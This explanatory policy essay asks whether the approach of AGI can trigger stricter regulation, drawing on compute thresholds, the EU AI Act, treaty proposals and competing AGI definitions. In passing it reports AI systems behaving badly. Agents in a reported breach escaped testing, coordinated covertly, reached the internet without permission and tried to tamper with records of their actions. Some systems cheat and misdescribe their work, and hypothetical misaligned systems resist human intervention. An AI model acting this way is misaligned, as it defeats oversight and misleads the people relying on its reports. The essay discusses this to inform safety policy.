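# Can a Phase of AGI Development Serve as a Regulatory Trigger?

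## What is a regulatory trigger, and what phase would it be tied to?

A regulatory trigger is a condition that, once met, brings a legal duty, power or prohibition into effect. Most areas of law contain some. A US bank with $250 billion in assets comes under closer scrutiny from the Federal Reserve, and a business with less than $500,000 in annual revenue is exempt from certain record-keeping duties. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which an expert working group wrote at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, gives both examples. It treats a threshold as a simple decision rule under which anyone who exceeds a fixed value gets closer scrutiny.

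In AI regulation, the quantity that triggers a rule is usually training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments might regulate AI systems after training, describes this kind of trigger as broadly established in advanced economies. Some proposals instead use a phase trigger, which would bring stricter rules into force when AI development enters a named stage, usually the approach or arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI).

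### The vocabulary of the stage

AGI is AI that matches humans across a broad range of cognitive tasks, though people dispute which humans, which tasks and how well. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a group that evaluates AI systems, gives the common definition as a hypothetical system at or above human level on the vast majority of cognitive tasks. It also lists alternative definitions based on economic value, profit or growth. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks, but this definition is disputed too. METR defines it as AI that outperforms every skilled human at intellectual work, while some bills define it more broadly.

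A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of leading AI companies, includes models within a year of the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks. Some models therefore always qualify, and a model can stop qualifying because others improve. On most accounts, though, developers reach AGI only once. Laws aimed at frontier models can therefore apply today, usually through a compute threshold, while a law aimed at AGI can't apply until developers reach it.

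### The five parts of a trigger

Environmental lawyers have more experience than AI lawyers with how triggers fail. *Decision-Making Triggers, Adaptive Management, and Natural Resources Law and Planning* (Schultz and Nie, 2012) examines plans in which US land agencies commit in advance to a particular action if monitoring produces a particular result. Critics of those plans asked who sets the trigger point and where, who does the monitoring, what exactly follows, and whether anyone can enforce it. If we also ask how the rule ends, a trigger has five parts: a condition, a measurement, a body that decides, a consequence, and a way of lifting the rule.

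The European Union's AI Act has all five. *Article 51* sets the condition, which is that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities". Because that phrase is hard to apply directly, the Act adds a measurement, presuming such capabilities in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations. *Article 52* gives the decision to the Commission. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The consequence is a further set of duties, including risk assessment and the reporting of serious incidents. To have a designation lifted, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission can also amend the threshold as the technology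 changes.

In that scheme, training compute is a proxy, an easily measured quantity that stands in for the property a rule is meant to regulate. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for new institutions to govern frontier AI, explains that regulating by capability would be more direct, but a proxy is useful because governments often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it.

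The danger is that the proxy may no longer match the rule's purpose. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* calls this "governance misspecification" and illustrates it with the Outer Space Treaty. The drafters wanted to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space, so they banned placing them "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a system that could carry nuclear weapons through space without completing a full orbit, which the wording did not strictly cover.

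A trigger can fail because of one weak part even when the others are sound. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, but Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the law defines such incidents narrowly, around death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk, so the breach did not trigger a mandatory report. The weak part in that case was the condition. *The California Report* cites an earlier New York AI rule whose weak part was the deciding body, because companies determined for themselves whether the rule covered them, and a great many concluded that it did not.

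The fifth part, lifting the rule, gets the least attention and would be especially difficult with a phase trigger. A rule that begins when AGI is near might end when AGI arrives and a stricter rule replaces it. But if the forecast was wrong and AGI does not arrive, no event marks the end of the phase, so somebody has to declare that it is over or that it never began.

### Scope, steps and prohibitions

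Triggers do three separate jobs, and a condition good enough for one may be useless for another.

The most modest use of a trigger is to determine who is covered at all, as the revenue figure in American labour law does. Another is to raise duties in steps. In the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of such models, while the European Commission describes the safety chapter as relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced ones. The third use is to prohibit. Schultz and Nie make a similar distinction using the colours of traffic lights. A yellow-light trigger is a warning to an agency to do more to protect a resource or to slow its extraction, and a red-light trigger marks a legal standard that nobody may cross.

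AI companies have adopted private versions of such triggers, called if-then commitments. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes their form: if a model has capability X, then precautions Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development if they are not. Its main example is a model that could coach a malicious novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. Most such commitments were voluntary when the paper was published, though it notes that regulators could enforce them. They can require additional precautions or prohibit further development. OpenAI's framework at the time called for stronger protection of a model's weights at a "high" level of capability, and ruled out further development of a model that remained at "critical" after precautions.

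The consequences of error differ greatly between these jobs. If a scope trigger covers the wrong company, the company does unnecessary paperwork. If a prohibition takes effect by mistake, it stops a lawful business, and if it fails to take effect when it should, the harm it was meant to prevent may happen. A vague condition is therefore more tolerable when less depends on it.

One U.S. statute already refers to AGI but attaches few consequences to it. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the annual defence law enacted in December 2025, set up a Pentagon steering committee to write policy for systems more advanced than any now existing, including those that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". The text does not define AGI, as Lawfare, a publication on national security law, observed. A ban would need a definition, but the omission does little harm here because the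 committee's job is to meet every quarter, study the subject and contribute to a report due by January 31, 2027. The whole section expires at the end of that year, regardless of how AI has developed by then.

### A point and a phase

"AGI has been reached" describes a point. "AGI is near" describes a phase, a stretch of time whose beginning somebody has to locate.

Law works well with triggers that occur at a definite point in time. *Law, the Rule of Law, and Trigger Laws* (Wallace-Wolf, 2026) defines American "trigger laws" as laws whose content depends on the Supreme Court finding that same content constitutional. Their trigger is easy to identify because a court ruling has a date and a text, and Wallace-Wolf objects to them on other grounds. The arrival of AGI would be harder to identify, since people would argue over whether it had happened, but they would at least be arguing about systems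 that exist and that somebody could examine.

A trigger tied to "approaching" AGI also requires a forecast. To decide that AGI is near, a regulator needs a threshold for what counts as AGI, a measure of how capable the best systems are, and an estimate of how quickly developers will close the gap. Tests can measure current systems, but nothing observable when the rule takes effect can prove the estimate right. If progress then stalled for twenty years, AGI would not have been near, and the rule would have taken effect by mistake.

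The word is also ambiguous because a system can be close to AGI in ability or in time. The last missing ability might take a decade to develop, while a very limited system might be a year away from a much better successor. Section 1535 allows both readings. It covers systems that "approach" AGI, which seems to refer to ability, but it also requires the committee to analyse the "forecasted trajectory" of technologies that could enable AGI, which refers to time. DefenseScoop (2025), reporting on the bill, quoted IBM's description of AGI as "a hypothetical stage" in the development of machine learning. A further question is whether the phase belongs to the whole field, so that every developer comes under the rule on the same day, or to one developer at a time.

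Other triggers also rely on forecasts. The EU's duty to notify begins when a provider learns that it *will* cross the compute threshold, and if-then commitments can include what the Carnegie primer calls a "buffer", so that precautions start when tests suggest a dangerous capability is fairly close. But people can check those forecasts later, because the developer plans and pays for the compute, and the dangerous capability has been written down. With AGI, two experts could agree on every test result and on the pace of progress and still disagree about how near it is, because they define it differently. The Institute for Law & AI warns of a related problem, a version of the "AI effect" in which people always see real AGI as about to arrive and rarely see it in a system already on the market. If people applied a law this way, they would keep concluding that AGI is near without ever concluding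 that it has arrived.

### One duty, written four ways

A legislature that wants developers to submit their models to outside testing can make that duty concrete. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which governs the Commission's own evaluations of general-purpose models, a provider may have to provide access to its source code, its model weights (the numbers that training produces) and the infrastructure that hosts the model. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations, after checking their ties to the provider over at least the previous twelve months.

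Without a duty of this kind, outsiders get only the access the developer offers. Goyal and colleagues report that in the only external investigation of the Hugging Face breach, three researchers worked for six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed beforehand. The researchers could not query the main model involved.

The legislature still has to decide when the duty begins, and it could write that condition in at least four ways.

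| The duty to test begins when... | Facts the rule needs | Who holds them | When they become available |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is near | A definition of AGI, the state of the best systems (unreleased ones included), a forecast | Each developer knows about its own systems; the forecast is a judgement | Never with certainty beforehand |
| a model can break into a defended computer network | The result of a test | Whoever ran the test, usually the developer | After training |
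| training takes more than a stated number of operations | A count of operations | The developer, and perhaps the operator of its data centre | Before training, as an estimate |
| a customer uses the product to screen job applicants | How customers use the product | The customers, and sometimes the company that hosts the model | After release |

A major advantage of the compute version is that it applies early. As *The California Report* observes, developers estimate training compute for their own budgets before they begin, so they know in advance that the duty is coming and can prepare. Its weakness is verification. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the existing rules in all three jurisdictions it compared rely on figures reported by the developers themselves. The EU already has something close to this version. Its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* commits signatories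 with models in the upper tier to bringing in independent external evaluators, unless they can show that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. Models usually enter that tier through the compute presumption.

Basing the duty on a capability ties the rule more closely to the danger, but it also makes the rule circular. A developer that never tests whether its model can break into a network never produces the evidence that would oblige it to let others test. The usual solution is to require a cheap screening test of every developer. The Carnegie primer describes tests that are strictly easier than the dangerous task, so a model that fails them is unlikely to manage the task itself, and only a model that passes needs the expensive examination. Results can still mislead, because a model may show an ability only when testers prompt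 it differently or give it better tools, or may pass because it has memorised similar problems. An outsider with access to the model can at least check a result by repeating the test, which isn't possible with a developer's compute records.

A trigger tied to use depends on what people do with a model, and those people may have no contact with its developer. *The California Report* notes that developers may lack information about downstream impact, especially with open models, which anyone can download and run. A model that its developer keeps in-house would also escape testing, however capable it was, if the list covered only uses such as screening job applicants and not work inside the company.

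The phase version requires the most facts, and nobody has all of them. The companies that would bear the duty hold the best evidence about the most advanced systems, but each can see only its own share. The phase version also depends on whether AGI is near, which is a fact about the state of the field, while the other versions depend on what a particular model can do, what went into its training, or how people use it. If the law means the field as a whole, a developer could inspect its own model thoroughly without learning whether the duty applied, and a rival's unpublished result might trigger the duty.

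## Why tie rules to the approach of AGI?

Most people who want stricter rules as AGI approaches know that this phase would be hard to recognise. They accept the difficulty because they believe that AI's worst dangers will come from a kind of system developers are still trying to build, and that governments will be too late if they start drafting rules once it exists. They also argue that a future trigger is easier to agree on, doesn't restrict developers today and gives rival states a threshold to negotiate over.

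### The danger of losing control

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023, published in *Science* in 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues describe how people could lose control of AI. They start from the race to build generalist systems that match or exceed people at most cognitive work. There is no fundamental reason for progress to stop at the human level. Developers can't reliably give such systems the goals they intend, because the reward signal in training only approximates what they want and the training data never covers every situation. An autonomous system that has learned the wrong goal would have reason to stop people from intervening. It might copy itself across servers, as computer worms do, or win people's trust and acquire money. Even if no system schemes, competition adds to the danger, because companies and armies that keep paying humans to check an AI's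 decisions may lose to rivals that don't. Eventually, people might permanently lose the ability to intervene.

This argument needs a system that is both general and autonomous. A program that predicts how proteins fold can beat every biologist at that task and still be unable to hide on a server or persuade people. Anthony Aguirre (2025) includes both properties in his definition of AGI in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay on how governments could prevent AGI. He finds "human-level AI" too vague and instead requires high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence together. He argues that people are so effective because they have all three, and that a machine with all three could replace them wholesale.

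Supporters want the rule to begin as AGI gets close, before anyone has built it, because they expect little time to act afterwards. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) expect AGI to come before superintelligence and to shorten the path to it by automating AI research. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

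This is a good reason to put general, autonomous and highly capable systems under stricter rules than others. It is a weaker reason to start those rules at the human level, because some loss of control can happen earlier. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the Hugging Face breach as such a case. OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 agents to work in isolation from one another. They coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. This happened regardless of whether the agents counted as AGI. Other grave dangers don't require autonomy, and Aguirre himself would probably put an expert virology system under closer scrutiny even if it were narrow and passive.

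### Agreeing before the rule binds anyone

Laws and treaties take a long time. Aguirre notes that the EU's AI Act took effect about three and a half years after it was proposed. A treaty would be slower. Jerome Glenn, who heads the Millennium Project, a futures-research organisation, wrote *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities* soon after the release of ChatGPT. He thought that an AGI treaty and a system to enforce it might take ten or twenty years or more. Some experts at the time expected AGI within ten to twenty years. If both estimates were right, drafting had to start immediately.

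Rules are also politically easier to adopt before AGI exists. Aguirre expects enormous pressure to use a system once a company has spent a fortune on it. Before the system exists, nobody knows for certain who will build it, and a sceptic who thinks AGI is fifty years away can vote for a rule that he expects to place no burden on anyone until then. Bengio and colleagues call on governments to adopt policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones and relax if progress slows. They think such policies are feasible even while people disagree about timelines. They reason similarly about safety cases, in which a developer makes a structured argument that its system's risks are acceptable. A limited system is easier to prove safe, so people who expect little from AI should also expect this requirement to be easy to meet.

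This is the best argument of the four, I would say, for anyone designing a law under uncertainty.

Tying rules to AGI makes early agreement easier only while the signatories disagree about when AGI will arrive, and that disagreement has narrowed. Several participants in a January 2026 expert discussion noted that forecasts of AGI had shortened over time (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). The companies that would bear the duties are also among those that expect AGI soonest, so the rule doesn't look remote to them. If the condition is vague, early agreement only postpones the dispute, since parties that signed because AGI seemed far away will contest whether it has arrived once money depends on the answer.

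Bengio and colleagues avoid part of this problem because their milestones are specific capabilities rather than AGI. They want outside auditors to look for dangerous capabilities, including self-replication, breaking into computer systems and making pandemic pathogens widely accessible. If worrying capabilities appeared, governments would need the power to license development, restrict a system's autonomy or halt work until protections were ready. Bengio and colleagues also want large safety margins because tests can miss an ability.

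The promise that requirements will relax is harder to understand. A model that can break into a power station's network remains just as dangerous if later models are delayed. Relaxing requirements makes more sense for duties that depend on the pace of progress, such as how often a developer must report, than for duties that depend on what a model can do. Chan and colleagues, whose paper shares seven authors with the earlier one, have since focused more on pace. They want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges, and they propose collecting evidence that includes the share of AI research performed by AI systems.

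### Leaving today's developers alone

Most AI developers will never build anything like AGI, so a law that covers only systems close to it need not affect them. In September 2024, 230 political, business and academic figures signed The Millennium Project's *Open letter to the President of UNGA*, which asked for a UN convention on AI. According to Mindplex's *UN General Assembly President Requested to Convene Special Session*, the convention would have one section for narrow AI and another for AGI. A firm whose software reads X-rays could ignore the AGI section. Bengio and colleagues likewise want to spare low-risk uses and academic research, and to concentrate scrutiny on the few most powerful systems.

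Aguirre works this out in the most detail. He would impose strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm whether or not it was at fault, on systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system that lacks one of them could return to ordinary liability. A self-driving car would qualify because it is narrow, and a modest personal assistant because it is weak. A licensing scheme would follow, with these tiers:

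| Tier | What puts a system in it | Duty before training | Duty before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | None | None |
| 1 | Strong in one | None | Depends on risk and use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Register with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three, which Aguirre calls AGI | Get approval for a safety and security plan | A safety case guaranteeing limited risk, plus controls such as a permanent kill switch |
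| 4 | Over 10²⁷ operations in training, or 10²⁰ per second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Tier 3 depends on AGI, but the ban in tier 4 depends on computing power, because Aguirre wants the definition of anything a government prohibits to be as crisp as possible. He concedes that, for AGI, "by no extant definition will everyone agree if or when it exists". The ban also would not have to come after AGI. In his example of how it might begin, the US government immediately asks companies to stop any new training run that might exceed the limit.

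His scheme also shows how quickly AI systems can reach a tier meant for future ones. By his examples, GPT-4 was strong only in generality. Strong autonomy means performing tasks with many steps without significant human oversight, and strong intelligence, in a general model, means matching experts across a broad range of tasks. Eighteen months after his essay, Chan and colleagues reported that Anthropic's systems were completing 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March 2026. They also reported that the best systems still cheat, misdescribe their work and fail at some tasks outright. One regulator could reasonably put those systems in tier 3 and another could leave them in tier 2. If they belong in tier 3, a trigger meant to spare today's developers already covers the largest of them.

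Tier 3 also requires a forecast, because the developer must get its plan approved before training, when nobody can test how autonomous or intelligent the model will be.

### A line that states can share

A government that restrains its own companies while a rival continues gives up its lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Each state therefore needs the others to stop at the same point, and needs a way to verify that they have. AGI is an appealing stopping point because rivals have the same reason to fear it. Aguirre observes that if humanity loses control to AI, the US government loses control of the United States and the Communist Party loses control of China.

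The council of former UN General Assembly presidents (UNCPGA) took up the idea and convened an expert panel, with Glenn as chair and Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among its members. The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (May 2025) reports that the panel warned AGI could emerge within the decade. The panel asked for a General Assembly session on AGI, a global observatory, a certification system, and work towards a convention and an agency.

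AGI is the subject of the panel's plan, but it would trigger hardly any of it. The observatory, for example, would start monitoring as soon as states set it up. The exception is the convention, which would have tiers of risk and "red lines or tripwires on AGI development" (reprinted in dw2, *Governance of the transition to AGI*, 2025). The panel did not define the tripwires itself but cited work on capabilities and risk. Its footnotes, which UNCPGA's *Governance van de overgang naar kunstmatige algemene intelligentie (AGI)* (2025) carries in Dutch translation, refer to a Carnegie paper on "tripwire capabilities" and to a proposed *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*. That proposal sorts AI by risk, with no international regulation for the lowest tier and common licensing rules for a higher one.

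Scientists who have tried to draft shared red lines have also defined them by specific conduct. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), says that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or on its own carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses. A state could accuse another of crossing either line without first proving that the system was AGI.

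The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues goes further and uses numerical limits instead of any stage of development. It defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could test for that safely, so the draft presumes that anyone who develops AI without authorisation and beyond its limits is aiming at superintelligence. States would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, and training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a declared facility within 120 days.

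Scher and colleagues would rather limit training by what the resulting system can do, and they use computing resources only as "an available proxy". They also point out that treaties often use numerical caps because these prevent disputes about wording. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. That precedent supports setting a shared threshold, but it is an argument against using AGI as the threshold. An earlier proposal, *Taking control* (2023), also responded to fear of advanced AI with a numerical limit. It called for a multinational AGI consortium to enforce a global compute cap, also at 10²⁴ operations.

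The draft treaty's duties apply as soon as it takes effect, whatever stage AI has reached, and its compute ceiling is lower than the amount used to train some models already on the market. Scher and colleagues argue against waiting to pause because the field can't reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear. They add that once somebody has trained a dangerous model, governments must control its use as well as its training. Only the end of the restrictions would depend on something like a phase. States might lift them after alignment research, which tries to make AI pursue the goals people intend, had built a record of success over years.

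### Always near

Critics can object that a restriction lasting as long as AGI is near will never end if AGI is always near. The forecasts around the UN proposals give this objection some support. The 2024 declaration that called for the expert panel reported that many experts thought AGI achievable within one to five years. In June 2025, slides from The Millennium Project (2025) put it within five. By May 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2026), a briefing for the same council of former presidents, had divided AGI into three stages. It reported that some people say the first has already happened, and that the second could come in two to five years. A second-stage system can rewrite its own code and improve itself, abilities that Glenn's earlier paper had counted as part of AGI. A law that used the earlier description would therefore not yet be in force, though one that used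 the new first stage might be.

Aguirre points out that over ten years, expert estimates of the time until AGI fell from decades or even centuries to less than ten years, so the forecast date has not simply moved back as time passed. Progress also gives the forecasts some support. According to Chan and colleagues, the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, whereas in 2023 they managed tasks that take experts seconds. This is a fair answer to the charge that people call AGI "near" only out of habit, but a regulator still can't use it to decide when to lift the rule.

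How much this matters depends on what society loses while the rule is in force. Bengio and colleagues argue that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early, which is plausible for reporting duties and audits. Society would lose much more under a ban, including whatever medicine and science would have gained. Scher and colleagues openly accept that loss. They expect their proposed halt might last decades, and their draft would let either the United States or China veto any loosening of the limits. They think even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies this. Someone who thinks extinction is far less likely will see the open-ended halt as the draft's main fault.

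### A reason to wait

A future trigger can also let a legislature avoid acting now. It could pass a severe law that takes effect only when AGI arrives, take the credit, and do nothing about the misinformation and discrimination that algorithms already cause. This worry has real support on the UN's scientific panel on AI. Glenn's briefing quotes Bengio, the panel's co-chair, as saying that its members care much more about current harms, inequality and concentrated power than about anything hypothetical, and that the panel has no working group on AGI. The resistance to taking up AGI came from ordinary academics as well as from members with ties to industry.

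Bengio and colleagues reject the choice between present and future risks because the two often share mechanisms and solutions. Their plan includes duties that would start at once, such as incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Aguirre wants legislators to clarify liability immediately, because that doesn't require detailed technical standards. The objection therefore doesn't apply to these proposals, but it would apply to a law that did nothing until somebody declared that AGI had been reached.

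The record at the UN is less encouraging. In May 2026, twenty months after the open letter, Glenn was still looking for member states to request a special session on AGI. The next meeting of the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, in May 2027, is about AI in general.

A phase trigger also can't work unless some duties apply before it takes effect. Chan and colleagues note that companies use their most advanced research systems internally first, and that existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover such use or don't specify what to measure. Without reports on internal use, a government could not tell that AGI was near until a company chose to announce it. For its AGI clause to work, a legislature would have to start collecting these reports years before the clause applied.

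## Do the definitions of AGI describe the same phase?

The definitions of AGI in use measure different things, so the date AGI arrives depends on which one is used. Some are based on how a system's work compares with people's, and others on its individual mental abilities, how efficiently it learns something new, or whether it could do most paid work. A model can meet one definition but not another, so a law that used the term "AGI" without defining it would leave a regulator or a court to choose between them.

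### Compared with which people?

"Levels of AGI" (Morris et al., Google DeepMind, 2023) classifies AI systems by performance, or how well they do a task compared with people, and generality, or how wide a range of tasks they do that well. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) gives the thresholds. A "Competent" general system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "Expert" one at the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" one at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everybody. The systems of around 2024 reached only "Emerging AGI", the level below Competent. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, reached the Virtuoso level, but as a narrow system.

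Anyone who borrowed the word "AGI" from this grid would have to say which level they meant. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026), the lowest level already has "AGI" in its name, but the Competent level matches most earlier ideas of AGI. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes the grid as placing current systems below any genuine AGI. A law could therefore be in force on one reading and not on the other.

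Morris and colleagues also provide no test for the grid; they describe what future benchmarks would have to cover and leave others to build them. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the grid allows a system to be only "narrow" or "general", and propose five degrees of generality instead. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) offers a taxonomy of the abilities an AGI should match, because existing tests miss parts of human cognition and lack sound comparisons with human performance.

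DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg uses a simpler scale. In an interview covered in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he describes "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. "Full AGI" covers the whole range of human cognition, including rare feats such as developing a scientific theory or composing a symphony. Under Legg's test, a system would first have to pass tests of all the typical tasks. Teams with full access to its workings would then look for a weak point, and the system would qualify if they found none after months of searching. A regulator using this test could not reach a verdict quickly, and a system would fail if there were even one ordinary task it could not do.

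Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind founder, requires AGI to have the full range of human cognitive abilities. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* describes his proposed "Einstein Test", in which a system trained only on what people knew up to 1911 would have to derive general relativity by itself. Very few physicists would pass. Two founders of the same laboratory therefore use "AGI" for very different levels of ability, that of a typical adult and that of Einstein.

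### Ten abilities and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most exact definition, which is AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists derived from over a century of test results. Each of the ten abilities counts for ten points, and a score of 100 is AGI. Graders can assess the tasks by hand, using whatever tests are best at the time.

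| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed at simple tasks | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

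GPT-5 equals or beats GPT-4 in every row, so no choice of weights could put it behind. Most comparisons are less clear. Suppose one system scores 10 out of 10 in nine abilities and zero in storing memories, while another scores 8 in all ten. Equal weights put the first system ahead, 90 to 80, even though it could never learn anything lasting from its work. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether such a system should be called generally intelligent. The total is an arithmetic mean, as *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes. A geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so a single zero would reduce the result to zero for both the first system and GPT-5.

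Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the total score can mislead. They compare a system that scores 90% but has no long-term memory to a person with amnesia, and recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. They also warn that workarounds, such as feeding a model enormous amounts of text to make up for missing long-term memory, can make a system look more general than it is.

For a safety law, a bigger problem is that the scoring scale stops at human level. GPT-5 gets the same ten points for mathematics whether it does calculus like a good graduate or better than anyone alive. A model could also be able to break into a power grid but score below 100 because it can't keep a rhythm or steer a mouse pointer, skills worth one point each. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that AI able to create pandemic pathogens, or to run cyber campaigns against critical infrastructure, could arrive before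 or after AGI. A rule that applied only at 100 points might take effect too late to address either danger.

### Learning something new

François Chollet, an AI researcher, objects to measuring intelligence by performance. He argued in 2019 that a high benchmark score shows skill, which developers can produce with enough training data. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives his definition of AGI as a system that can efficiently acquire new skills and solve problems nobody designed it for. The ARC Prize Foundation runs tests based on this idea. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

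The foundation's current test, ARC-AGI-3, puts a system into turn-based games with no instructions and no stated goal, so the system has to work out what counts as winning as it plays. When ARC Prize (2026) launched the test in March, humans scored 100% and the best AI scored 0.26%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%.

That score came from an adapted setup, which preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, where a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The setup can also change which model leads. ARC Prize's results table lists GPT-6.2 at 100% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, but on the standard setup Claude leads by 81.2% to 70.3%. A legal threshold of 75% on the standard setup would therefore cover Claude but not GPT-6.2.

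An earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 96.7% in the adapted setup with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its best result in the standard setup, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. OpenAI and ARC Prize had already disagreed over an older model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the setup along with the model, while ARC Prize wanted identical conditions for every developer so that scores would be comparable. Both positions are reasonable for different purposes. A safety rule should probably use the higher score, since anyone who wants a capability will choose the setup that brings it out.

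Even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't establish AGI on Chollet's definition, because a set of games is a small part of "any skill a human can" acquire. Lukas Donkers, the first game developer hired for the benchmark, says in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that an unsolved benchmark is good evidence that AGI has not arrived, but that solving it doesn't mean AGI has arrived.

Results from small systems have since partly supported him. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) cut an open model down to fit on a single graphics card and scored 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard. Frieder credits many separate engineering choices rather than any one breakthrough. On the older ARC-AGI-2, a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69%. The winning entry in 2025 had scored 24%, though on a different set of puzzles.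 A model that small would hardly count as AGI under any other definition.

### Paid work and autonomy

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition measures whether machines can replace workers, which many people care about, but it mixes ability with economics. Hendrycks and colleagues object that a narrow product like the iPhone can generate billions of dollars without being intelligent, and that a machine might match human thought in areas where nobody pays for it. The Charter also doesn't specify whether AI must be doing most of the work or only be able to do it.

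OpenAI has published evidence on part of this definition. Its *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, at about 40 minutes per task. But the company gave no result for the model on GDPval, its own test of professional tasks. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) concludes that this leaves open whether the model meets the Charter's standard. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) advertises professional outputs that match industry standards, but this claim concerns the quality of particular outputs and provides little evidence about most of the economy.

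The Charter's definition of AGI includes the word "autonomous", which matters to anyone who wants to regulate AGI because they fear losing control of it. Levels of AGI grades autonomy separately. The psychometric definition leaves it out, so a system that acts only when prompted could score 100. Chollet's definition doesn't state whether a system must set its own goals, although ARC-AGI-3 does test whether it can find them. A legislature worried about runaway systems could therefore adopt a respected definition of AGI that doesn't measure autonomy.

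### Grading the definitions

In June 2026 Aguilera Briones proposed DAF-AGI, a framework for judging whether a definition could settle a public dispute about AGI's arrival. It grades each definition high, partial or low on five criteria:

- Can people turn it into a test whose result competent judges would agree on?
- Does it fix a broad range of abilities in advance, so that nobody can pick favourable tasks afterwards?
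- Does it state whether the system must be autonomous?
- Does it specify whom or what the system has to match?
- Will the same rule give comparable results in later years?

A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from the outcome of applying it, who certifies that a system has met it, whether outsiders can check or appeal the certification, and who may change the definition. The audit does not grade the definition, because someone with an interest in the outcome can still write a sound one.

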